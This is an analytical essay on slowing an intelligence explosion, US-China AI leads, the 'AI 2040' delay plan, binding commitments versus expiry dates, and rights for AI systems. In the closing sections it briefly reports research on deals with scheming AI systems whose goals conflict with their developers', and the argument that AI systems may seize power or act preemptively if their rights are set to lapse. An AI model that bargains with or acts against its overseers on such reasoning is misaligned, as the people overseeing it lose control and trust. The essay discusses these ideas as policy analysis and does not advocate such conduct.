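An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems rapidly improve AI. Slowing it down would give people more time to react, but any country that slowed down would worry that a rival was speeding up. MacAskill is fairly hopeful about this problem because he expects rivals to spy on one another successfully, so each would soon find out if another broke an agreement. Countries would then face the same choice again and again, which makes cooperation much easier than in a single encounter.

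MacAskill also expects leaders to want to slow down. An economy that doubled every six months would be highly destabilising, and he thinks "those who are currently on top, politically" are unlikely to gamble on a new world order. This makes an agreement more likely, but it also fits what the critics suspect, since one of his reasons for thinking a slowdown is feasible is that it suits the people in charge.

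Several of his proposals rely on one country or coalition being far enough ahead to slow down or stop at the critical moment without losing its position. The United States could build such a lead by investing heavily, protecting its models from theft, attracting Chinese researchers and restricting chip exports. Once ahead, it could slow its own progress by keeping human decisions essential to AI research. It could also refuse to pool its companies' computers, since pooling them would roughly triple the computing power available for the largest training runs.

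A lead could come from an agreement instead. China might let the United States go through the intelligence explosion alone if the Americans credibly promised to share power and benefits and to respect Chinese sovereignty. MacAskill argues that sharing would be in the American interest, because 80% of a very large pie is much better than an 80% chance of the whole pie. The two are equal on average, so his argument assumes that the last fifth would add little to the happiness of an already extremely rich country. That is plausible for wealth, but a president who wanted above all to dominate China might prefer the gamble.

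MacAskill himself warns that these plans carry a strong risk of creating a single extremely powerful entity, and so of autocracy. He therefore prefers three versions:

- one leading country in which power is spread out, for instance across several companies
- a coalition of democracies that balance one another
- a project that includes the whole world

The first two would reduce the danger of a dictator, but only the third would give people outside the leading country or coalition a say in when the slowdown ended. MacAskill thinks a joint project with China is extremely infeasible in the current political climate, though he points out that Britain and France became allies in the early 1900s after centuries of war.

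### Who pays for a technological lead

To keep a lead, a country has to hold others back or advance faster than they do. A US rule of November 2026 meant to hold China back also puts burdens on other countries. The United States already banned sales of its most advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese companies could rent American chips in other countries. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) reports that overseas data centres serving companies in countries including China, Russia, Iran and Cuba now have to identify their end users. The rule also adds licensing requirements for chips sold to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where US officials see a higher than normal risk that chips will be diverted.

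The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from getting round existing restrictions on sensitive technology, and cites national security. This official purpose does not include slowing an intelligence explosion, so a government that wanted only to win the race could have written the same rule.

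The rule is meant to disadvantage Chinese developers, but some of the burden falls on people who are not in the AI race. A Brazilian university or a Malaysian hospital that wants more computing power may have to wait while its supplier applies for an American licence. Officials at the US Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, and such institutions had no vote on it.

These people bear a burden now, whatever the leader does later. Someone who favours slowing down from the front could answer that they gain too if the leader later uses its lead to make AI safer. If the leader races on instead, they will have helped to build a lead that only made the leader more powerful.

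### Fast change also favours those ahead

People without power still have a reason not to want AI to develop as fast as possible, because a small lead is worth much more when growth is fast. If an economy doubles every 20 years, a country that is one year ahead of an identical rival is about 3.5% richer. If both economies double every six months, the country with the same lead is four times as rich as its rival.

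Differences in growth rates matter even more. In *Introducing Plan A*, the writer Scott Alexander imagines that the American economy grows by 150% a year and the Chinese economy by 100%. After ten years, the American economy has grown about nine times as much as the Chinese one, and the United States could easily crush China.

MacAskill describes how a temporary lead in AI could become permanent. The company or country that builds superintelligence has to decide whose orders the AI will follow, and the obvious choice is the builder's own governing board. Superintelligent labour might soon make up more than 99% of the economy. The board could then decide what happened to the rest of the world, including whether to give power back.

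Delaying AI mainly helps people who hold political power today, because it postpones the upheaval that might remove them, while rapid progress mainly helps those who lead in AI today. A senator with no interest in technology may therefore prefer delay, while the head of a leading AI company prefers a race. Most people belong to neither group. For them, speed is the greater danger if the winner could shut them out for good, but delay is worse if those who control it never end it.

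Slower progress also gives weaker countries more time to use their influence. Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan supply essential parts of the chip industry, and MacAskill expects this to give them substantial bargaining power early in an intelligence explosion, because new factories take a long time to build. They can hardly finish a negotiation if that early stage lasts three months, but if it lasts ten years they can demand a share of the benefits. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* argues that mid-sized powers could also build frontier models together. That would spread power more widely, but another competitor at the frontier could make a slowdown harder to arrange.

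### A plan to delay superintelligence until 2040

A delay would be less open to the charge of favouring the powerful if other countries and companies could catch up while it lasted. *AI 2040*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, aims for this kind of delay. The group presents its detailed scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040, when it would otherwise have arrived in 2030. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its authors, argued in an interview for Axios' *First look* that the delay would give society more time to prepare.

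Alexander, who wrote some of the text, says that under the deal the two governments would locate the world's AI chips, move them to licensed data centres and let each other's inspectors in. The AI Futures Project estimates that they could find 98.5% of existing chips. Companies would keep training models under a shared ceiling that rises over time, and would publish their research so that rivals can catch up and outsiders can check for dangers. In the mid-2030s, the governments would pause development with AI systems about as capable as the best human experts and use those systems to work on safety.

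The plan would change who holds the options. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* cites figures from the plan in which the United States' share of the world's computing power falls from 80% to 35% by 2040, while China's rises from 8% to 20% and that of all other countries from 12% to 45%. The plan also compensates people for some of what they lose. Only a small minority of Americans still have jobs by 2040, but all Americans receive a "citizen's dividend", which rises from $25,000 a year in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035.

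It does much less to change who decides. Alexander writes that other countries would join as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers", who follow the rules in return for access to AI and a share of the wealth. Countries with 45% of the computing power would therefore have almost no formal say over how anyone used it. Their data centres might still give them some influence in practice, especially if either great power needed their help.

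Even between the two great powers, the plan has no procedure for settling disputes. The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* cites a passage in which regulators disagree about a new training method, and the American president and Xi Jinping bargain, threaten and yell at each other until Xi gives way. In general, governments ban what most nations consider unsafe, with each nation's opinion "weighted by bargaining clout". The critic objects that countries sign agreements largely to replace such contests with rules. One of the plan's authors replies that they debated how much structure to impose, would welcome a better proposal, and think transparency would be better than the present situation even if governments had to muddle through. That may be true, but the strongest countries would still decide when the delay ends.

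The critic also worries about surveillance, because inspectors could read most of what passes through the world's AI systems, and nearly all business and politics in the scenario relies on those systems. The plan's author answers that surveillance would be worse in other likely futures, and that the plan would still work if far more AI use were private. A reader replies that whoever carries out the plan could leave out such protections. The United States and China would have to agree on inspections to trust each other, but they wouldn't need to protect anyone else's privacy.

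### When spreading power makes a delay less stable

Tom Davidson's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* argues that the plan could make a later race much more dangerous. During the pause, computing power would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that every tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. If the deal collapsed in 2033, the explosion would therefore be about 25 times as fast, and progress that would have taken a year would take two weeks. If it collapsed in 2040, the explosion would be about 600 times as fast, and the same progress would take less than a day. More countries would also be able to start an intelligence explosion.

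To deter cheating, each side would build its data centres where the other could destroy them, the Americans in Mongolia and the Chinese in Canada. Davidson doubts that either side would carry out the threat. If the United States cheated, China would have to sacrifice its own data centres, along with the factories and robots that made up most of its economy, and the Americans might already have copied their best models elsewhere. In a comment on *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, someone who worked on the plan's forecasts puts the chance that the deal breaks down or seriously weakens before 2040 at about 50%.

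Davidson suggests that governments should ban new chip factories and data centres at first and let AI improve slowly through better software, because this keeps options open. Governments could lift the ban if it turned out badly, but they would find it very hard to demolish valuable data centres once they were built. He isn't sure which approach would be safer in the end, so he prefers to start with the one that is easier to reverse.

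But a ban on new chips would leave the United States with most of the world's computing power. The more reversible plan therefore does more to preserve the present distribution of power. Davidson sees this as an advantage, because he fears that AI 2040 would strengthen China and that a decisive Chinese victory would probably end in a single global dictator. Someone in Beijing could reason the same way about the United States, which leads now. In his reactions to the plan, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports the view that China might accept equality with the United States but would never sign a deal that made American superiority permanent. Another commentator expects the Americans to insist on staying ahead, in which case there may be no agreement that both countries would sign.

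### Asking for consent

The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and controllably, and strong public support. The requirement for public support means that people without bargaining power would also have to agree, whereas AI 2040 leaves the decision to governments that have such power.

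This partly answers the objection, because a president or chief executive who benefited from a race could not end the ban alone. It would also prevent a leading country from launching superintelligence as soon as its own experts were satisfied. But the Statement doesn't specify whose support counts or how to measure it. If only the American and Chinese publics counted, nearly four fifths of humanity would have no say. If every country had to agree, each would have a veto. And a government that does not hold free elections could claim public support for whatever it had already decided.

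Requiring scientific consensus has a similar weakness. It protects people from a company that ignores warnings, but a minority of experts could prolong the ban by refusing to be convinced, much as Hanson feared. Some might have good reasons, while others might work for governments that wanted the ban to continue.

The Statement also requires consent only to lift the ban. People who oppose the ban, perhaps because they are ill and hope for new medicine, would have to win over scientists and the public before anything changed. If the ban had an expiry date, its supporters would have to win each renewal instead. People who mainly fear extinction will prefer the Statement's rule, because a mistaken launch could kill everyone, while those who mainly fear a permanent regime will prefer an expiry date.

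## Futures that require binding commitments

An expiry date protects people from a rule that nobody can end. But it also means the rule may not last, and some arrangements are worth having only if people expect them to last. Critics therefore object that some good futures require a *commitment*, in which people deliberately remove or penalise their own later options. Committing makes sense when having an option leaves a person worse off. The option may tempt her or make other people distrust her, or the thing she wants may be impossible while she is free to end it.

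### Temptation

Kreps's theorem covers only people who never prefer a smaller menu. In 2001, the economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer modelled people who sometimes do, such as a dieter who picks a restaurant because it doesn't serve burgers. In their model, each item x has a long-run value u(x), which is how she ranks it when nothing tempts her, and a temptation value v(x). A menu A is worth

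U(A) = max [u(x) + v(x)] − max v(y), with x and y each chosen from A.

She picks the item with the highest sum of the two values. The model then subtracts the temptation value of the most tempting item on the menu, whether or not she picked it. Dean (2017), in *Preference for Commitment*, illustrates this with three dishes:

| Dish | Long-run value | Temptation value | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salad | 4 | 0 | 4 |
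| Fish | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Burger | 1 | 4 | 5 |

- A menu with only salad is worth 4 − 0 = 4.
- A menu with salad and a burger is worth max(4, 5) − 4 = 1. She eats the burger.
- A menu with salad and fish is worth max(4, 3) − 1 = 3. She eats the salad, but resisting the fish costs her 1.

The burger harms her because she will eat it, and the fish harms her even though she won't.

The invented welfare state could have the same problem. It keeps 400 caseworkers so that it can take the work back from AI agents, but every new finance minister can save money by dismissing them. If keeping them has the same values as the salad and dismissing them has the same values as the burger, a minister free to choose will dismiss them, and the state will end up with 1 instead of 4. A law setting a minimum number of caseworkers would prevent this by limiting ministers' option to dismiss them, so that the state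 keeps its option to take the work back.

The idea of temptation is harder to apply when a commitment binds people other than those who made it. A dieter who chooses a restaurant to avoid eating a burger is restraining herself. But if one minister hires caseworkers and another dismisses them ten years later, the second may simply disagree with the first, and calling the dismissal a temptation takes the first minister's side. The philosopher Jon Elster had compared constitutions to Ulysses having himself tied to the mast, but *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) concedes that the people who write constitutions often want to bind others.

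Commitments can also backfire on people who misjudge themselves. In another of Dean's examples, salad has a long-run value of 5 and no temptation value. A burger has a long-run value of 1 and a temptation value of 9, but the dieter thinks its temptation value is only 5. She signs a contract that fines her 2 if she eats a burger, which lowers both of the burger's values by 2. She expects the burger's total value to fall from 6 to 2, below the salad's 5, so that she will choose the salad. Its total actually falls from 10 to 6, so she eats the burger and pays the fine. She ends up with a long-run value of −1, instead of the 1 she would have had without the contract. Governments that agree to pause AI development could make a similar mistake if they set penalties without realising how much they will want to break the agreement.

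### Promises that nobody believes

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling showed that the power to bind oneself can be valuable in dealings with others. Companies benefit from their legal right to be sued, because few people would lend to a company they couldn't take to court. Schelling also imagined a kidnapper who wants to let his victim go but fears she will identify him. She would gladly promise to stay silent, but she has no way to make herself keep the promise once she is free.

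Suppose a farmer can pay 3 now towards a canal that she will share with her neighbour. It will bring her 5 later, but only if he keeps maintaining his half. He is free to stop, and she thinks there is a 50% chance that he will carry on, so she expects to get back only 2.5 and declines. If he could bind himself to maintaining his half, she would gain 2 and he would have a canal. Because he is free to stop, he gets no canal, even if he never intended to stop.

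He could offer her a larger share instead, but to break even she would need a gain of 6 at a 50% chance and 30 at a 10% chance. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* applies this reasoning to AI systems whose goals conflict with their developers'. An AI that doubts that people will keep their side of a bargain needs better terms before it will cooperate.

Distrust can also explain why elites sometimes give up power. In *Liberalism Forever*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) draw on a model by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson. In the model, when a revolt threatens, the rich would rather pay higher taxes than risk losing everything. But the poor expect the rich to cut those taxes once the threat passes, so they revolt anyway. Giving the poor the vote makes the promise of higher taxes believable, because taking the vote back would require a coup or very broad consent.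 Goldstein and Salib accept that if revolt became impossible, elites would have no special reason to make such a commitment, but they aren't convinced that AI will make revolt impossible.

### Sharing the benefits of AI

Promises to share the benefits of superintelligence have this problem on a huge scale. MacAskill suggested that China might let the United States go through an intelligence explosion alone in return for a share of the benefits. But by the time the share was due, the United States might be strong enough to keep everything.

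Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) gives an example of how much both sides could gain from a reliable promise. The United States and China each control 10 units of resources and have an equal chance of gaining a decisive advantage. The winner will control 10,000 units and the loser 1. Each cares about the order of magnitude of its resources, so going from 10 units to 100 is as good as going from 100 to 1,000. The gamble is therefore worth only as much to each country as a guaranteed 100 units, while an even split would give each 5,000.

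They can make this deal only while they are uncertain who will win. An even split appeals to both as long as each has at least about an 8% chance of winning. At 5%, the weaker side would have to accept a smaller share, and once the United States was sure to win, it would have no selfish reason to share. This is an important exception to the economists' argument for waiting, because learning more never hurt the planner deciding alone about her forest, but two rivals who learn which of them will win lose the chance to insure each other against defeat.

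China's decision also depends on how much it trusts the promise. Suppose it must stop competing in return for 5,000 units, and would be left with only 1 if the United States broke its promise. Given how China values resources, it should accept only if it thinks there is at least a 54% chance that the promise will be kept. The United States could therefore lose a deal it wants because its president is free to break the promise.

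No court has authority over two great powers, so they would have to enforce the deal another way. They could grow at the same pace, each retaliating if the other grew too fast. Each could give authority to AI systems designed to enforce the terms even against its own government, or they could jointly build an AI-controlled military force to enforce them. Forethought is more hopeful than not that some combination of these methods would work, but warns that one side might secretly prepare to break away and that leaders might find them too strange to trust.

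Goldstein and Salib doubt that people who can already use contracts, elections and legislation would want bargains as strong and lasting as AI could make them. Their doubt is plausible for citizens of one democracy, but much less plausible for the United States and China. A promise between the two countries may need the same enforcement mechanisms that defenders of open options fear, because whatever prevents a president from breaking a good agreement also prevents her from leaving a bad one.

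Early deals can be bad. In the 1990s, the Russian government gave every citizen vouchers for a share of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with very high inflation and knew little about shares, so they quickly sold their vouchers for trivial sums, and a few insiders became extremely rich. Forethought worries that people could sell their claims on space resources just as carelessly. It suggests limiting how much anyone can stake, perhaps to 10% of their eventual claim, and letting an impartial judge cancel deals that were clearly unwise when people made them.

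### Goods that need a commitment to exist

The farmer in the canal example would pay if she knew that her neighbour would carry on, so she doesn't strictly need a binding promise. Some other goods require a binding commitment even when the forecast is perfect. A slave whose kind owner will certainly never beat him is still at his owner's mercy, because he has no right that his owner must respect. Similarly, a minority whose freedom of worship depends on this year's majority has only permission to worship, not a right, even if every future majority will renew that permission.

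Long projects mainly need protection from repeated reconsideration. If a town takes 100 years to build a cathedral, a new council might decide every ten years whether to continue. If each of ten councils has a 90% chance of continuing, the town has only a 35% chance of finishing, so the cathedral can fail without any council being hostile or foolish. If a rule made the work hard to stop and raised each council's chance of continuing to 99%, the town would have a 90% chance of finishing.

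Some ways of life depend on a binding commitment. A monk who takes lifelong vows gives up the option of leaving, and giving it up is part of what he values. Someone who stays in the monastery only as long as it suits him may follow the same timetable, but he is living a different kind of life. A people who regard their law as a covenant with God likewise value being bound by it. Parents have to choose between introducing a child to many ways of life and raising the child deeply in one, and a society that insists on keeping every arrangement open to revision has largely chosen the first for its members.

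Defenders of open options can answer that people could bind themselves locally while the wider society stays open. A Happier World, in a video based on MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, recommends charter cities in which Marxists, environmentalists or anarchists could each live under their own laws, so that everyone could see how their ideas worked. These cities would allow many ways of life, but they can't fully satisfy people who want a covenant. If residents can leave, the laws bind only those who still accept them, and if they can't, the city imprisons people who were born there and never agreed to its laws. Some commitments also can't be made locally, such as a promise between the United States and China.

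### Paying to keep doors open

People often find it hard to give up an option even when they would gain by doing so. In *Keeping Doors Open*, Shin and Ariely (2004) had 157 people play a computer game with three doors, each leading to a room where a click earned 3 cents on average. Players had 100 clicks, and moving to another room used one. All the doors stayed available for some players, while for the others each door shrank with every click made elsewhere and vanished for good after 15 such clicks unless they went back to it first.

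Players with shrinking doors changed rooms 16.7 times on average, and the others 7.5 times. Since every room paid the same on average, the most profitable strategy was to stay in one. The players with shrinking doors gave up 14% of what they could have earned, and the others gave up 8%. Some of this switching was reasonable, because nobody had told them what the rooms paid. But in a later experiment, some players learned in advance that the averages were equal, and the threat of losing a door still made them switch more. A 3-cent fee per switch didn't remove the effect either.

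In the last experiment, some players could bring back a vanished door without penalty. They had no practical reason to stop a door from vanishing, yet they switched rooms 10.4 times on average. That was closer to the average for players whose doors vanished for good (12.8) than for players whose doors never shrank (6.1). Shin and Ariely concluded that people keep options open more because they dislike losing them than because they want flexibility.

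*Foraging for Alternatives* (Neth, Engelmann and Mayrhofer, 2014) found people more sensible. In the study, 63 students played a similar game in three imaginary casinos. They heard that the longer a player stayed in a room, the more the machines paid in one casino and the less they paid in another, while payouts in the third didn't change. The threat of losing a room increased switching in all three casinos, but by far the most where the students expected payouts to fall. This makes sense, because someone whose present option is getting worse needs alternatives. Keeping many options open is more wasteful when each one improves with time and effort, as a friendship or knowledge of a language does.

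These findings apply to societies only in part. The players risked a few cents, and losing a door mattered little because the rooms behind the doors were so similar. A society that loses the ability to stop a dangerous AI system could lose everything, and it can't briefly try out a future and then return, as the players could with a room. Shin and Ariely also tested individuals, and a parliament with a budget and an opposition might behave differently. Each player bore the losses from her own reluctance to give up options, whereas a government can shift such losses to other people.

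The experiment with free reopening suggests a useful test for anyone who says she values reversibility. If the welfare state could rehire experienced caseworkers at any time for nothing, would she still want to keep 400 of them on the payroll? If so, she has a reason besides reversibility, perhaps that she dislikes seeing them go or is concerned for their jobs. The casino experiment suggests asking whether a society's present arrangements wear out or improve with use. Courts and universities often improve over generations, so a society that kept switching between alternatives could miss out on that improvement.

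### Leaving some choices open

A person can commit to part of a plan and leave the rest open. In *Commitment Vs. Flexibility*, Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2003) study a saver who values flexibility because she will learn more about her needs, but also values commitment because she expects to be tempted. They identify the conditions under which the best rule is to require her to save at least a certain amount and let her do as she likes with the rest.

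Suppose a woman earns 100 a month. Ideally she would spend 50 in a normal month and 70 when she is ill, but temptation makes her spend 10 more than she should.

| Rule | Normal month | Month of illness |
|---|---|---|
| Spend freely | 60 (10 too much) | 80 (10 too much) |
| Always spend 60 | 60 (10 too much) | 60 (10 too little) |
| Save at least 30 | 60 (10 too much) | 70 (ideal) |

The minimum does better than either complete freedom or a fixed plan. The law that protects the 400 caseworkers would work similarly, because ministers could still decide everything else about the welfare system. A constitution that forbids torture but lets parliament set tax rates also works this way.

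A single limit works for the saver because she is tempted in only one direction. But governments that control AI may be tempted either to launch superintelligence too early in order to beat a rival, or to prolong a pause because it keeps them in power. A rule that prevents only one of these mistakes could make the other more likely, so a good commitment might have to limit both how soon a pause can end and how long it can last.

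### Jefferson and Madison

Thomas Jefferson thought that no generation should bind the next. In a September 1789 letter to James Madison, which MacAskill quotes in his essay for Forethought, he wrote that "the earth belongs always to the living generation". He proposed that laws and constitutions expire after 19 years, because he calculated from mortality tables that half of the adults alive at any time would be dead after about that long. Enforcing them for longer, he wrote, was "an act of force and not of right". He didn't think the power to repeal a law was enough, because factions, bribery and legislative obstacles can stop a majority from getting rid of a law it no longer wants.

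Madison replied in February 1790. He feared that a constitution remade so often would lose the respect that comes with age, that each revision would stir up factions, and that the country might be left without a government if the old one lapsed before people had agreed on a new one. Most property rights depend on laws, so they would lapse too. People would fight over whether to restore them, and as the date approached, they would have less reason to work on anything with distant benefits. Madison also thought that the dead could fairly leave obligations to the living, who inherit their improvements. A debt that paid for defence against a conqueror, for example, might benefit later generations even more than the generation that borrowed the money.

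Madison's practical objections are strongest when every law lapses on the same day with no replacement, and weaker against a single agreement that stays in force while its members negotiate the next one. Intelsat, the satellite network, worked this way. Its interim agreements of 1964 gave Comsat, the American member, about 61% of the votes. The permanent agreements, which took effect in 1973, limited any one member to 40%, so the countries that had accepted American control at the start later got better terms.

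MacAskill's reauthorisation clauses would apply Jefferson's idea only to new laws and institutions. He suggests a term of, for example, 20 years, or one measured by how much computation has taken place. Measuring by computation makes sense if AI speeds up history, since a society could then change more in two years than it used to in 20. But ordinary citizens would find it harder to follow, and a government with many computers might be able to bring the reauthorisation date forward.

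### What an expiry date destroys

Whether a commitment still works with an expiry date depends mainly on how much of its benefit comes before that date. Suppose the farmer pays 3 for her share of the canal and then gains 1 a year for five years. If her neighbour's promise lapses after four years, she gains 4 and should still pay. If it lapses after two, she gains only 2 and should refuse, unless she thinks the chance that he will renew it is at least one in three. Intelsat's members could benefit from its satellites within a few years, so the interim terms did little harm.

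A temporary deal to insure two great powers against each other's dominance is fragile. If the United States and China agree to share resources for 20 years, and one of them becomes dominant in year 15, the other may lose everything in year 21. Knowing this, both have a reason to race for the strongest position before the deal expires, and it might collapse early.

A review date weakens a commitment less than an expiry date does. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 allowed for a review after 30 years, partly because its members didn't know how valuable the continent's resources would be. Forethought thinks this may have made the treaty possible. But the treaty didn't lapse after 30 years, so a country that wanted to exploit Antarctica couldn't free itself just by waiting. A review suits agreements that protect something fragile, while expiry suits powers that people might abuse, such as the power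 to enforce a pause.

An expiry date changes some goods even when renewal is certain. A monk who takes vows for 20 years has not taken lifelong vows. If parliament had to renew the right not to be enslaved every 19 years, everyone who depended on that right would be left waiting for the next vote.

### Rights for AIs

Rights for AI systems are a hard case because there are strong reasons both for and against making them permanent. MacAskill lists them among the decisions that should be temporary, since nobody yet knows what they ought to be. He expects almost all future beings to be digital, so a permanent mistake would affect most of the lives ever lived. But he also argues that rights to good treatment and to payment for work would give AI systems less reason to seize power. A right that will soon lapse is a poor incentive, because an AI that expects to lose its savings has a reason to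 act before that happens.

This argument doesn't require AI systems to be conscious. In Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?*, Alexa Pan of Redwood Research points out that they only need to respond to incentives. If some of them are conscious, there is also a moral reason to make certain rights last.

A single expiry date for all AI rights would be a mistake, because the rights differ in what people lose if they get them wrong:

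- **Protection from cruelty.** If AI systems turn out to feel nothing, people will have lost little by not tormenting them. This right could be permanent. A right never to be switched off is different, because people might have to keep an ever-growing number of copies running forever.
- **Property.** A law that lets AI systems earn money could expire for future work, while the systems keep what they have already earned. This would also answer some of Madison's worry about property.
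- **Votes.** An expiry date might not work at all. Suppose a country with 100 million human voters gives the vote to one million AI systems, whose number doubles every month. After seven months they have a majority, and they can renew their own right when it comes up.

Goldstein and Salib suggest limiting AI systems' share of the vote or how fast they may reproduce. They compare this to how the US Constitution puts some decisions beyond the reach of ordinary laws. To keep the option of changing their minds about AI voters, people would then have to entrench the limit, and AI voters might reasonably resent that.

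If nobody votes on renewing AI systems' rights, the rights can either lapse or continue, and neither default is neutral between people who support the rights and people who oppose them. If the rights lapse and AI systems go back to being property, the companies that profit from owning them need only block the renewal. MacAskill expects companies to train AI systems not to ask for rights, in which case the systems couldn't argue for renewal themselves. If the rights continue unless people vote to end them, the burden falls on people who think the rights were a mistake.

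### The lock-in paradox

MacAskill calls the general problem the "lock-in paradox" in a passage from *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that Robin Hanson quotes in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*. He argues that people need to lock in some institutions and ideas "to prevent a more thorough-going lock-in of values". If they locked in nothing, he says, the ideologies that produced the most military power and tried to eliminate their rivals would eventually suppress all the others. He wants to protect certain forms of free speech and encourage political experiments, and he suggests international norms that would stop any country from becoming too populous.

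A binding commitment can keep many options open by closing one. Germany's 1949 constitution, for example, forbids any amendment that would abolish democracy or the protection of human dignity. German voters can still change nearly everything else, but they cannot give up their power to make further changes.

The harder problem is deciding what to lock in and who should enforce it. Hanson objects that a central power strong enough to limit competition between countries could freeze the world's values, and probably sooner than competition would. He similarly fears that a long reflection would need a world government. Schliesser (2022), in *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, observes that most of MacAskill's historical examples of lasting lock-in resulted from conquest. He notes that many schools of philosophy flourished in ancient China while it was divided among warring states, and he thinks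 MacAskill pays too little attention to the institutions that prevent empires and keep cultures diverse.

Goldstein and Salib name some institutions that might do this: regular elections, separation of powers, and individual rights. Because elections let people remove bad rulers peacefully, the losers can accept defeat, knowing they may win next time. Locking in these institutions seems safer than creating a global regulator because they divide power rather than concentrate it. But they still need courts and officials to defend them, and a democracy that is careful at home can conquer its neighbours.

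Free speech and regular elections also embody values. Free speech protects blasphemers and missionaries, and regular elections prevent people from settling any policy question for good. A Happier World's video names free speech, reason, reflection and empathy as values to lock in, and calls the paradox of locking them in one "we're happy to live with". Someone who wants her descendants to keep a covenant forever has less reason to be happy with it. A society that permanently protects the right to reconsider has also made a binding commitment, and that commitment rules out the future she wants.
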